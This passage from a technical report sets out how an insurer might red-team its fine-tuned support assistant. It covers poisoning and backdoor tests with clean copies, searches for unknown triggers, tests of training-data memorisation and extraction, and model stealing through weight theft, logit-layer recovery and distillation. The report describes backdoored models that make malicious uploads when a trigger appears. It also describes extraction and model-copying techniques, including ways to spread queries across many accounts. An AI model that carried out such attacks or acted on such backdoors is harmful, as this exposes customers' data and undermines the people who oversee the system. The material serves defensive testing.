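### A test with a clean copy

The insurer can test all three targets without poisoning its live service. The testers build two isolated copies of the pipeline, including the forms, filters, search index and training software, and fill both with the same synthetic records. They then plant content in one copy and leave the other clean. The planted content is marked with a unique invented word so that the testers can find every trace of it afterwards.

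Testers should plant the poisoned data using only an ordinary contributor's access. They submit tickets through the public form, as in the injection test. To add to the old conversations, they hold a support chat and let the usual export and cleaning steps run. Pasting examples straight into the training file would show what an intruder with access to that file could do, but little about what a customer could do.

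For the archive, the testers could invent a "Heron" policy whose rules require a receipt for every repair, then file a ticket claiming that the insurer doesn't ask for one. They put 200 differently worded questions to each copy, then delete the ticket and ask again:

| Invented result, out of 200 | Clean copy | Poisoned copy | Poisoned copy after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The planted ticket enters the context | 0 | 150 | 0 |
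| The assistant says no receipt is necessary | 2 | 40 | 2 |
| The assistant gives the correct rule | 190 | 110 | 189 |

The clean copy shows that the model makes this mistake twice without the ticket, so the ticket accounts for about 38 of the 40 false answers. The ticket also reduced the number of correct answers by 80. The other 42 were replaced by answers that were vague or wrong in some other way.

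For the old conversations, the testers fine-tune the same starting model twice with the same settings, once with the planted examples and once without. The backdoor should be harmless, such as adding a meaningless code word whenever someone mentions the Heron policy. Pallakonda and colleagues avoided a false alarm by making a similar comparison. Their larger poisoned models scored 6 to 8 points lower than the original on a test of tool use, but a model trained only on the clean conversations did too, so fine-tuning itself had caused the drop.

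One training run per copy isn't enough. In one of their settings, four runs that differed only in their random starting point produced attack success rates from 23% to 99.7%. The insurer should repeat each run several times and vary the number of planted examples, perhaps using 50, 250 and 1,000. If this costs too much on the full model, it can at least use a smaller model to check whether the planted examples get through the filters.

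The testers then wait to see whether a filter, an alert or a reviewer catches the planted content. If nobody does, they give the data team one planted ticket and ask it to find the rest. The team can search by account and date if it has recorded who submitted each item and when. Otherwise, it may have to read through the archive.

Removal has to cover the index, caches, agent memory and any tickets the assistant has answered since. If the insurer saves those answers in its archive, the assistant could later retrieve its own mistake as a precedent or learn it in the next round of fine-tuning. Searching for the invented word will find exact copies, but the testers also need to repeat the 200 questions, because a summary may have kept the false rule without the word.

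To remove poisoning from a fine-tuned model, the insurer has to return to an earlier version or train again without the planted conversations. This is possible only if it has kept the old model, the data and a record of which data produced which model. The rollback test measures how long this takes and checks whether the restored service matches the clean copy. It can also reveal that the backups don't go back far enough. If someone planted the content in March and the oldest backup dates from April, that backup will contain the planted content too.

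### Searching for an unknown trigger

In that test, the testers know the trigger because they chose it, but they have to guess when someone else may have poisoned the model. A trigger of three tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possibilities. Trying them all at 1,000 attempts a second would take nearly 4,000 years. A million random attempts would have about a 1 in 125 million chance of including the right one.

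Trying each possibility once might not be enough either, since the file-path trigger failed about half the time on the 4-billion-parameter agent. The testers would also have to recognise the harmful behaviour when it appeared, and the trigger might be longer than three tokens or might not be a fixed phrase at all. Pallakonda and colleagues used the date as a trigger. Testers who thought of that could try a few dozen years in a minute, but otherwise they could test for months in 2025 without setting it off.

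Standard benchmarks don't help much to detect poisoning, because they measure average behaviour without the trigger. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models in the study by Hu and colleagues averaged 58.5% on general tests, and the clean model scored 58.3%.

One way defenders can try to expose a hidden behaviour without its trigger is to make the model's choice of tokens much more random. At the highest setting Pallakonda and colleagues tried, their poisoned models made the malicious upload on 2% to 4% of ordinary prompts. The clean model never did in 12,000 trials across the settings they tested. At a rate of 2%, 300 independent prompts would expose the behaviour more than 99% of the time. However, the researchers knew which upload to look for, and they tested only one harmful action in one family of models.

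Other methods examine the model's internals. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for a backdoor whose trigger was a specially formatted version of the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases about deployment highest among its candidate triggers. None of them set off the backdoor, but investigators could use them to decide where to look. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) separated prompts containing a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly by examining patterns inside the model. They already knew the triggers, which made the task easier than finding a new one.

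Provenance checks narrow the search by tracing where the data and the model came from. If a backdoor takes 90 or 1,000 examples, the attacker has to get all of them into the training data. The insurer can list every account, employee and contractor who supplied an unusual number of conversations, and inspect those first. But an attacker could spread the examples over many accounts. The evidence for this approach is also indirect, because none of these studies found a backdoor by tracing its source.

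Filtering by content is a poor substitute. The filters that Graf and colleagues tested rejected about 94% of the pages with planted comments, but they also rejected 93% of those with ordinary comments, so they barely distinguished poisoned pages from clean ones.

The insurer can compare a downloaded model's digital fingerprint with the one its publisher lists. This would catch a copy that someone altered after publication, but not a backdoor in the original model. Comparing two fine-tuned copies of that model wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because the "clean" copy would have it too.

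## Testing whether a model reveals customer data it was trained on

The insurer's old support conversations can also harm customers when nobody has tampered with them. If the fine-tuned model has memorised part of a conversation, it may repeat it to a stranger. The permission checks on search and tools can't prevent this, because the model can produce the text from its weights without a database query.

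### How a model memorises a record

Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make each next token of the training text more likely. Thousands of conversations contain the words "burst pipe", so the model can learn the phrase without retaining any one of them. But nothing else in the training text helps to predict the digits of one customer's policy number, so training can make those digits more likely only by storing them in the weights. Each time the number is repeated, the model learns it more strongly. Repeated and unusual details are therefore the most likely to be revealed.

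A model can reveal its training data even when developers train it carefully. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) added a sentence containing an invented social security number to 5 MB of financial news. They stopped training before the model began to do worse on new text. When they typed the sentence up to the first few digits of the number, the model completed the rest.

A model can also be trained on a number many times without memorising it, provided it can copy the number from its input. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B on about 10,000 banking queries. Some came from invented customers, and the model had to include each customer's four-digit reference number in its reply. When the customer's message left the number blank, the model needed only 16 appearances in training to rank the typical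 number first among all 10,000 possibilities. When the message contained the number, the model learned to copy it, and even after 64 appearances it ranked the number little better than chance once the researchers hid it.

This suggests that a policy number is relatively safe if the customer types it and a claims handler repeats it. A doctor's name that the handler looked up and added to the reply is probably more exposed, because nothing earlier in the conversation reveals it. The experiment didn't test details that appear only in the customer's message, because every invented number also appeared in a reply.

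### Weights or context

When an answer contains a stranger's details, the insurer needs to know whether they came from the model's weights or from its context. The source matters because the insurer can correct a faulty search permission straight away, but a memorised record stays in the weights until the insurer retrains or replaces the model.

The same conversation may be in both the ticket store and the fine-tuning data, so testers switch off retrieval, tools and memory, and start a new session for every prompt. They also send the same prompts to the model as it was before fine-tuning. If that version produces the same detail, the detail was either a guess or came from earlier training data.

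The testers then repeat the prompts through the full service, with its production filters on, to see what a customer could obtain. A filter might block policy numbers, but someone who stole a copy of the weights could run the model without the filter.

### Extraction tests

In an extraction test, the tester tries to make the model reproduce a record from its training data. The tester usually types the beginning of the record, called a prefix, and compares the model's continuation with the original. A recovery rate means little without the attack budget, which is the number of prefixes and attempts the tester used.

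In the best-known attack on a commercial chatbot, described in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), researchers had ChatGPT repeat one word indefinitely. After several hundred repetitions it began producing other text, most of it nonsense but some of it copied from the training data. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), the attack produced training data 150 times as often as normal use did. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reports two attacks that together recovered thousands of training examples. The work showed that training a model to be a polite assistant doesn't erase what it memorised earlier, though the 2023 rate is weak evidence about the models on sale now.

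Tests on fine-tuned models are closer to the insurer's situation. Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025), in *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, used emails from Enron, a collapsed energy company whose internal mail a US regulator published. They fine-tuned two small models on 14,500 ordinary emails and 2,000 that contained a phone number. They then typed the text that came before each number and took a single answer:

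| Numbers recovered when the email appeared in training | Once | Twice | Three times | Four times | Five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 33.5% | 37.6% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 73.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 44.8% | 60.8% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 94.4% |

These rates probably overstate the risk from a stranger, who would rarely have the exact text that preceded the number. The paper also doesn't report how many numbers the models could produce before fine-tuning. The Enron emails have been public for years, so the models may already have seen some of them.

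*Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling* (2026) compares extraction before and after fine-tuning on Enron emails, for a model that can fill gaps anywhere in a text. Before fine-tuning, extraction almost never worked. After five passes through the emails, four extraction methods had a precision (the share of their output that was correct) between 18% and 35%.

An attacker who can send many queries does not need the exact text. *Simple Yet Effective* (2025) tested federated fine-tuning, in which several organisations train one model together without exchanging their data. One participant tried to extract another's data by prompting the model with 71,006 prefixes of the kind that tend to precede personal details. Depending on the model, this recovered between 22.9% and 30.7% of 8,870 personal details that only the victim had held. The highest rate is one detail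 for every 26 prefixes, a workload that a script could easily handle unless the service limited queries.

Some other attacks need more access than the phone-number test, which needed only the model's answers. The survey *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) notes that extraction from fine-tuned models often assumes the attacker has the weights from both before and after fine-tuning. The insurer keeps its weights private, so an outsider would have to steal them first.

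### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a given record was in the training data. The tester already has the record and measures the probability the model assigns to it, since models tend to assign higher probabilities to text they were trained on. The result can itself be sensitive. If the insurer had fine-tuned its model only on disputed claims, anyone who showed that a neighbour's conversation was in the data would learn that the neighbour had a dispute.

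A common score is how often a test rates a randomly chosen training record as more likely to have been in the training data than a randomly chosen outside record. Random guessing would score 50%. The score is misleading when the two groups differ in some other way. Suppose the insurer trained the model on conversations from 2024 and compares them with conversations from 2026. The newer ones mention new products and open with a new greeting, so the model may assign them a lower probability for those reasons alone.

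Al Sahili and colleagues cite work by Meeus and colleagues showing that a simple word-counting program could almost perfectly separate training text from other text in widely used tests without using the model. When Duan and colleagues drew both groups of text from the same collection, existing methods often did little better than guessing.

The insurer can avoid this by setting aside a random tenth of its customers before training, then comparing their conversations with those of the other customers. It should also test whether a word-counting program can tell the two groups apart. If the program is right well over 50% of the time, the groups differ and the membership result is unreliable.

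Training data may still be extractable even if a membership inference test finds little risk. Hayes and colleagues found that a record's vulnerability to membership inference doesn't directly correlate with its risk of extraction. An attacker can still use the model's probabilities to sort right answers from wrong ones. In the phone-number test, both models gave a correct number a higher probability than an incorrect one about 91% of the time.

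### The exposure of a canary

Extraction tests miss a record that the model has nearly memorised. Carlini and colleagues devised a more sensitive measure, called exposure, which uses canaries. The tester writes a sentence with a blank, fills the blank with random digits and adds the sentence to the training data. After training, the tester uses the model's probabilities to rank every number that could have filled the blank:

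*exposure = log₂(number of candidates) − log₂(rank of the true canary)*

A six-digit canary has 1,000,000 candidates. If the true number ranks first, its exposure is log₂(1,000,000) − log₂(1) ≈ 19.9 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000 the exposure is about 10 bits, and at rank 500,000, halfway down the list, it is 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs when working down the model's list from the top.

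Even a number that was never in the training data has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking in the top 1,000. Testers should therefore keep some canaries out of the training data as controls. They also need the model's token probabilities to calculate exposure. If the insurer's provider doesn't supply these probabilities, the testers can only run extraction tests.

A customer may not see the number even when its exposure is high. Carlini and colleagues tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for suggesting words in emails, which learned from the mail of millions of users. They inserted one canary 10,000 times in a training run of about a billion word sequences. Its exposure reached 10, so it was about 1,000 times as likely as a random phrase but still far too unlikely to extract. They found no measurable memorization of canaries that made up only one in a billion sequences.

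### Testing the insurer's model

The insurer's testers could invent 200 policyholders, each with a random six-digit claim reference, and write a support conversation for each. They keep 50 as controls and put the others into the fine-tuning data. After training, they type the claims handler's reply up to the point where the reference should appear, and collect 20 answers per policyholder:

| Invented result for each group of 50 | Median exposure | References recovered |
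|---|---|---|
| Not in the training data | 1.0 | 0 |
| Appears once, and only the handler gives the reference | 3.5 | 1 |
| Appears five times, and only the handler gives the reference | 19.9 | 31 |
| Appears five times, and the customer gives the reference first | 1.2 | 0 |

The test is limited to 4,000 answers in total. An outsider might be able to write similar prefixes, because claims handlers often paste in standard paragraphs and customers who have received them know how they begin.

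Canaries that appear once are the hardest to interpret because other canaries can affect their exposure. In the banking experiment by Schwarzschild and colleagues, numbers that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.36 when every canary appeared four times. The median rose to 13.29, the maximum for four digits, when other canaries appeared more often. With a smaller model, moving the same eight appearances from the first fifth of training to the last also raised the median, from 3.26 to 6.80.

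The insurer should therefore train another copy of the model on data in which each canary appears only once, and try placing the canaries at different points in the training order. It should also repeat the test after each later round of fine-tuning. *Sleeping Secrets* (2026) examines whether further training can revive a model's memory of which email address belongs to which person.

### Reducing memorisation

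Removing identifiers before training is worth doing, but it takes staff time and never catches everything. Carlini and colleagues point out that lists of forbidden patterns miss typing errors and unfamiliar formats, and the automatic detector they tried to build missed some secrets too. Incomplete removal could make things worse. If the insurer's software deletes policy numbers from customers' messages but overlooks them in the replies, it recreates the conditions under which the banking model memorised most. Even a reply without identifiers may describe an accident so unusual that neighbours would recognise the person.

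Deduplication, which removes repeated text, requires little besides computing time. The phone-number results suggest that it helps but isn't enough, since Qwen still produced 44.8% of the numbers it had seen in only one email. If a customer rings five times about the same claim, her conversations will differ, so software that looks for identical text will keep all five, along with five copies of her phone number.

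Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can influence the trained model. It requires that, for any possible outcome of training:

*chance of the outcome with the record ≤ e^ε × chance without it + δ*

In differential privacy, ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection and δ (delta) is a very small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 1, adding or removing one conversation can multiply the chance of any outcome by at most about 2.7, apart from that allowance. During training, the software caps each example's effect on the weights and adds random noise.

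In an experiment with a small model, Carlini and colleagues reduced a canary's exposure from 31, at which they could extract it, to 1.1 by training with differential privacy at ε = 0.65. The model's prediction error rose from 1.17 to 1.69. At ε = 1 billion, which gives no useful guarantee, exposure still fell to 2.8 and the error rose only to 1.26, so in practice a little noise greatly reduced exposure. Training took 10 to 100 times as long. These figures date from 2018 and from a model with about 600,000 parameters, so the insurer would have to measure the changes in error and training time for its own model. It would also have to treat all of one customer's conversations as a single record, because a limit set per conversation gives much weaker protection to a customer who has had ten.

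Fine-tuning can't add customer records to the model if the insurer leaves them out of the training data. The assistant may then sound less like the insurer's staff and handle unusual requests less well. But the insurer mainly wanted the tone, and the lookup tool provides current facts about a claim, so a few hundred conversations that staff write about invented customers might be enough. The insurer could compare a model trained on those with one trained on real conversations, and use the real ones only if they made a difference customers would notice.

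### When a model counts as anonymous

The results of these tests also matter under EU law because the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) doesn't apply to anonymous information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection regulators, doesn't accept as a general rule that a model is free of personal data because it is only a set of numbers. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) tells regulators to judge each model separately, largely by how likely it is that someone could get personal data out of it.

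A model counts as anonymous only if two likelihoods are "insignificant" for every person whose data it was trained on: the likelihood of extracting personal data directly from the model, and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. Regulators should consider all the means that the company or anyone else is reasonably likely to use, given the cost, time and available technology. The opinion gives no numerical threshold.

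The insurer would struggle to call its model anonymous if testers recovered 31 of 50 canaries that appeared five times in the training data. A low average recovery rate wouldn't show that the model is anonymous either, because the standard applies to each person, and one customer's unusual file may be much easier to extract than the rest. A filter on the assistant's answers makes data harder to extract through queries, but the EDPB also wants regulators to consider direct access to the model, which bypasses the filter. Regulators may expect less testing of a model that only employees can reach than of one that anybody can download.

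A successful extraction can disprove a claim that a model is anonymous. The EDPB says that passing tests against well-known attacks is evidence of resistance to those attacks only. Because passing doesn't prove anonymity, regulators should also look at how the company chose and cleaned its training data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, and what it documented. If the insurer fine-tuned only on invented conversations, it would still need its supplier's evidence about personal data in the original model.

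## Testing for model stealing

The insurer's filters and query limits don't apply to a copy of its model that an attacker runs elsewhere. Whether that copy holds any customer records depends on how the attacker made it.

### Three ways to copy a model

| Method | Access the attacker needs | What the attacker gets | Risk to customer data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights | Permission to read the file, a backup of it or the hosting account | The whole model, including everything it memorised | High if the model learned from real conversations |
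| Recovery of parameters | Queries to a service that reveals token scores | So far, one layer of a large commercial model | No direct risk known |
| Distillation | A large number of ordinary answers | A different model that behaves like the original | Records that appeared in the answers, and help with preparing other attacks |

In distillation, the attacker sends a model questions, saves the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. Developers routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The copy learns only from the answers, so it can't contain a policy number that the insurer's model memorised but never revealed, while a thief who takes the model's weights gets that number too.

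A distilled copy can still help someone attack customers. In the OWASP AI Exchange's horse-picture example, attacks developed on a substitute model also worked on the original. A fraudster could try hundreds of hostile tickets on the copy and file only the one that worked, so the insurer's monitoring would record only that ticket.

Practising an attack on a stolen copy of a model works only if the copy shares the original's weaknesses. Research on model stealing distinguishes accuracy, which means doing a task as well as the original, from fidelity, which means giving the same output as the original for every input. A rival insurer that wants a cheap claims assistant needs accuracy, while a fraudster who tests hostile tickets on the copy needs fidelity, at least for those tickets.

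Sometimes the loss is only commercial. If the insurer fine-tuned its model on invented conversations and a rival distils it to copy its tone, the insurer loses some of the value of its work without any loss of customer privacy. The testers should say so in their report, because calling every copied model a data breach would draw attention away from real breaches.

### Recovering a layer in 2024

Attacks that recovered exact parameters from a model's outputs had worked only on small networks until Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, recovered the final layer of two commercial language models. Their method relies on how a model chooses its next token. The model first condenses its context into a list of numbers called the hidden vector. It then multiplies this vector by a matrix, W, to get one score for each token in its vocabulary:

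*scores = W × hidden vector*

The scores determine the token probabilities. The hidden vector is much shorter than the list of scores. In the early Llama models, for example, the vector has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, while the list has 32,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary.

Suppose a toy model has five tokens and a hidden vector of two numbers. Three prompts produce the hidden vectors (1, 2), (3, 1) and (2, −1):

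| Token | Its row in W (secret) | Score, prompt 1 | Score, prompt 2 | Score, prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| claim | (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| pipe | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| roof | (1, 1) | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| car | (2, 1) | 4 | 7 | 3 |
| the | (1, −1) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

For "car" on prompt 1, the score is 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 = 4. The attacker sees only the scores, but can notice that the prompt 3 column equals the prompt 2 column minus the prompt 1 column. Any further prompt will also produce a combination of the first two columns. Each set of five scores therefore contains only two independent numbers, from which the attacker learns that the hidden vector has two entries.

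Placed side by side, the same two columns almost reveal W. They give "claim" the row (1, 3), "pipe" the row (2, 1) and "roof" the row (3, 4). These rows differ from the secret values, but "roof" is still the sum of "claim" and "pipe", as it is in W. More queries won't recover the secret values, because doubling every number in W and halving every hidden vector would leave all the scores unchanged. The attacker obtains W × G, where G is an unknown invertible matrix, in this case two by two.

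Real models round their numbers, so the columns never match perfectly. Carlini and colleagues therefore used singular value decomposition, which ranks the independent directions in the data by size, and looked for a sharp drop. On Pythia-1.4B, a public model with a hidden vector of 2,048 numbers, the drop appeared after slightly more than 2,048 queries. Their estimates were within one of the correct size for five of six public models. For the smallest version of GPT-2, they estimated 757 instead of 768 because that model effectively uses only 757 dimensions.

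Commercial services don't return a score for every token. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens, and it let users add a bias that made chosen tokens more likely. The researchers used the bias to lift four tokens at a time into the top five, compared their scores with that of a reference token that stayed there, and repeated this for the whole vocabulary.

| OpenAI model | Length of hidden vector | Cost of finding the length | Cost of recovering the layer |
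|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI gave permission for the attack and confirmed the lengths. The researchers ran the full extraction only on ada and babbage, and deleted the data afterwards. They recovered none of the earlier layers and saw no obvious way to do so. They also knew of no immediate practical use for the layer they had recovered. The experiment exposed no customer records.

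OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. The attack costs about a tenth as much when a user can combine the bias with log-probabilities, so a provider can slow it by forbidding the combination. This doesn't stop the attack, because the researchers also found a way to recover the scores using the bias alone.

### The distillation campaigns alleged in 2026

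Distillation can be done through a service's ordinary features, and in 2026 US developers accused Chinese companies of doing it on a very large scale. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* describes a letter of 12 February in which OpenAI told a congressional committee that Chinese firms were using outside routing services to get round its access restrictions. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, alleges that three firms used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with the company's Claude models. It attributes over 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

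The alleged numbers grew during the year. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, reported on a letter to US senators that attributed nearly 29 million exchanges and 25,000 fake accounts to Alibaba between April and June. On 10 September Anthropic accused seven Chinese firms. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives these totals from the company's report:

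| Accused firm | Alleged exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot AI | Over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | June and July |

The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping months, so adding them would count some exchanges twice.

Three US agencies had made their own accusations two days earlier, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy.

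The accused firms have said little. According to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*, Moonshot declined to comment on the September report, and DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond to a request made outside business hours. China's Commerce Ministry said the accusations of industrial-scale distillation had "no factual or legal basis". In June, Chen and Zhang (2026) reported in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not replied to their questions. They quoted Tian Feng, who called the allegations an attempt to hold back a competitor. He used to run a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic accused in September.

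Outsiders can verify very little of this. Anthropic says it identified the firms from internet addresses, shared payment methods and details in the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Such evidence could be strong, but Anthropic's February post only describes the records and doesn't publish them. Anthropic also competes with these firms and uses the allegations to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that outside researchers pointed to the lack of evidence when US officials made similar claims about that model in July.

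The agencies' advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, after that period had ended and months after R1 came out. DeepSeek could have used it for a later version of V3, so the mistake may only be in the dates, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details without other evidence.

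The counts of exchanges, even if accurate, don't show how much the copies gained. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) makes the related point that the disclosures don't measure how much China's wider AI sector depends on distillation.

Anthropic's most worrying allegation for customers is that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded their users' requests to Claude and presented the answers as their own models' work. This would have sent people's questions to a company they had never dealt with. According to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, the forwarded traffic included working credentials for a Russian government database and material from a Chinese police case-management system. Anthropic also alleged that SenseTime trained on Claude transcripts bought from data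 vendors.

If the insurer's model supplier did the same, customers' claims could end up with another AI company or in a training set for sale. The insurer's testers would struggle to detect this from outside, because the answers would still come from the supplier's address.

### Downloading a dummy model

Testers start with the model's stored weights, since stealing them would expose the most customer data. They list every copy, including those on the training server, in staging, in backups and on the computers of any fine-tuning contractors. They then try to read each copy from an ordinary staff account and from the assistant's own service account.

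To avoid making another copy of customers' data, testers can place a dummy file with the same size and permissions beside the real model file, then download the dummy to a machine outside the network. A model with 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 16 GB, which a 100-megabit-per-second connection can transfer in about 21 minutes. An alert that staff read the next morning is therefore too late to stop the download.

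The insurer may have fine-tuned its model by training a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaving the general-purpose model unchanged. An adapter can be under 100 MB, too small to trigger an alert for large transfers. It also holds whatever the model memorised from the insurer's conversations. If the general-purpose model is public, a thief who steals the adapter can download the rest. The testers should therefore repeat the download with a dummy file the size of the adapter.

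If a provider hosts the model, the testers check who at the insurer can export it or change who else has access. They also check whether a stolen key would let someone query the model directly, bypassing the assistant's filters and query limits.

### Hidden settings and linked accounts

The server may return token probabilities that the chat window doesn't display, so testers inspect the traffic between the browser and the server for them. They also add the model provider's probability and bias settings to a request to see whether the server passes them on. Customers don't need either setting, so the insurer can block both without affecting them. Blocking the settings also denies attackers the probabilities that help them tell a memorised phone number from a guess.

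Next, the testers calculate how long it would take to collect enough answers for distillation:

*days needed = answers wanted ÷ (number of accounts × daily limit per account)*

If each account can get 1,000 answers a day, an attacker who wants 100,000 answers needs 100 days with one account or five days with 20. With a limit of 50 answers a day per account, the attacker would need 100 days with 20 accounts, or 400 accounts to finish in five days. Few customers ask an insurer 50 questions in a day, so the lower limit would inconvenience hardly anyone. To get 400 accounts, the attacker would need 400 policies or stolen logins, which are harder to get than accounts on a public AI service.

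The alleged campaigns against Claude suggest that limits per account aren't enough. Dividing the figures that Infobae reports gives these averages, assuming that every account was active throughout:

| Alleged activity | Exchanges | Accounts | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Nearly 3 million | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
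| Moonshot's forwarded requests, ten days | About 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

A limit of 1,000 requests a day would have stopped none of this if the firms had spread them evenly. Even a limit of 50 would not have stopped Moonshot's forwarded requests.

The insurer therefore needs to detect accounts that are being used together. Its testers can open 20 accounts for invented customers, all using the same device, payment card and timetable, and send 40 questions a day from each. If the insurer's software links the accounts, the testers remove one shared feature at a time until it stops linking them. They should also simulate an insurance broker whose 20 clients all connect from one office, because blocking the broker would block honest customers.

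### Detecting systematic questions

An attacker can avoid sharing a card or device between accounts, but the questions may still follow a pattern. The main signs of distillation, according to Anthropic, are many requests concentrated on a few subjects, repetitive wording and a focus on whatever would be most useful for training. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) lists further signs from the US agencies, including use without idle periods and new subscriptions that reach their usage limit almost immediately.

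For the insurer, a suspicious pattern might be thousands of questions that change only the damaged item and the policy type. The testers send such a series from their 20 accounts, then repeat it with varied wording and ordinary questions mixed in. Anthropic says one proxy network hid distillation this way, by mixing it with unrelated customers' requests. The most useful result is how many answers the testers collect before someone intervenes, since an alert after 90,000 of the 100,000 would be of little use.

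False alarms matter too. If the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the insurer's 200,000 customers, 200 honest people come under suspicion. Even if it also catches all 20 of the attacker's accounts, 200 of the 220 accounts it flags will belong to honest customers.

### Measuring how closely a copy agrees

The testers can train a copy of the assistant to find out what an attacker could do with its answers. Many model providers forbid customers to train other models on their outputs, so the insurer needs its provider's consent first. The testers collect the assistant's answers in staging using invented customers, fine-tune a public model on those answers, and put 500 new questions to both the copy and the assistant. The new questions should cover situations that weren't in the training set, because the copy could answer a reworded old question by repeating a memorized answer.

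Two answers agree if they give the customer the same facts and the same decision, whatever the wording:

| Invented result: model compared with the assistant | Answers that agree, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Public model before training | 210 (42%) |
| Copy trained on 10,000 answers | 320 (64%) |
| Copy trained on 100,000 answers | 405 (81%) |
| The assistant itself, asked a second time | 460 (92%) |

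The first row is necessary because any competent model will agree with the assistant on easy questions. The last row sets a realistic maximum, since the assistant doesn't always agree with itself. In this example, the larger copy gained 39 percentage points over the public model, 22 of them from the first 10,000 answers. If a detector had raised the alarm at 10,000 answers, the copy would already have made more than half its gain.

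A copy can agree closely with the original on ordinary questions without helping anyone steal records. To test whether it would help, the team develops 100 hostile tickets on the copy and another 100 on the untrained public model, then tries both sets on the assistant in staging. If the tickets developed on the copy succeed no more often, there is no sign that copying helped the attacker. The team also searches the copy for canaries from the original's fine-tuning data. If it finds none, and the answers used to train the copy contained no customer records, the insurer can reasonably treat the loss as commercial.

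### Defences and honest customers

Rate limits and blocked settings cause the insurer's customers little trouble, but some defences could harm them. Help Net Security reports that the US agencies advise providers to limit the depth of reasoning in answers to suspected distillers, or to switch them to a weaker model without telling them. For confirmed cases, the agencies suggest altering the answers. A customer wrongly suspected of distillation could then get a worse explanation of her policy without knowing why, and an altered answer could make her miss a claim deadline. The insurer would do better to slow down a suspicious account, ask its owner to log in again or pass the conversation to a member of staff.

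Altered answers may not fool someone determined to copy a model either. The agencies say the Chinese firms check the quality of what they collect to detect such countermeasures.

Watermarking adds a statistical pattern to the model's choice of words, which someone with a secret key can detect later. It doesn't stop anyone from collecting answers. At best, traces of the pattern in a rival's model would be evidence of copying. The copier can weaken those traces by rewording the answers before training on them. According to Infobae, Anthropic says Zhipu already "cleaned" the reasoning it extracted from Claude. Short answers, such as those about claim deadlines, also leave little room for a pattern, and forcing one could make them less clear. The testers can reword a sample of watermarked answers, train a small copy on them and check whether the detector still finds the pattern.

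Carlini and colleagues point out that a provider has to pool users' queries to catch an attacker who spreads requests over many accounts, and that this pool creates serious privacy risks. At the insurer, the pool would contain customers' questions about burst pipes, illnesses and divorces, and records of the devices they used. Testers should therefore try to steal the pooled data as well as the model.

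## Running the tests and scoring the results

The tests for injection, poisoning and memorisation described so far need about 4,800 answers from the insurer's assistant, and a second round after repairs would double that. Few companies can pay people to type so many messages, so most teams automate part of the work. Automation changes which leaks a team finds and how much it can trust its results.

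### People, attack libraries, models and agents

| Tester | How it works | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Reads each answer and decides what to try next | Attacks that work once in several hundred attempts |
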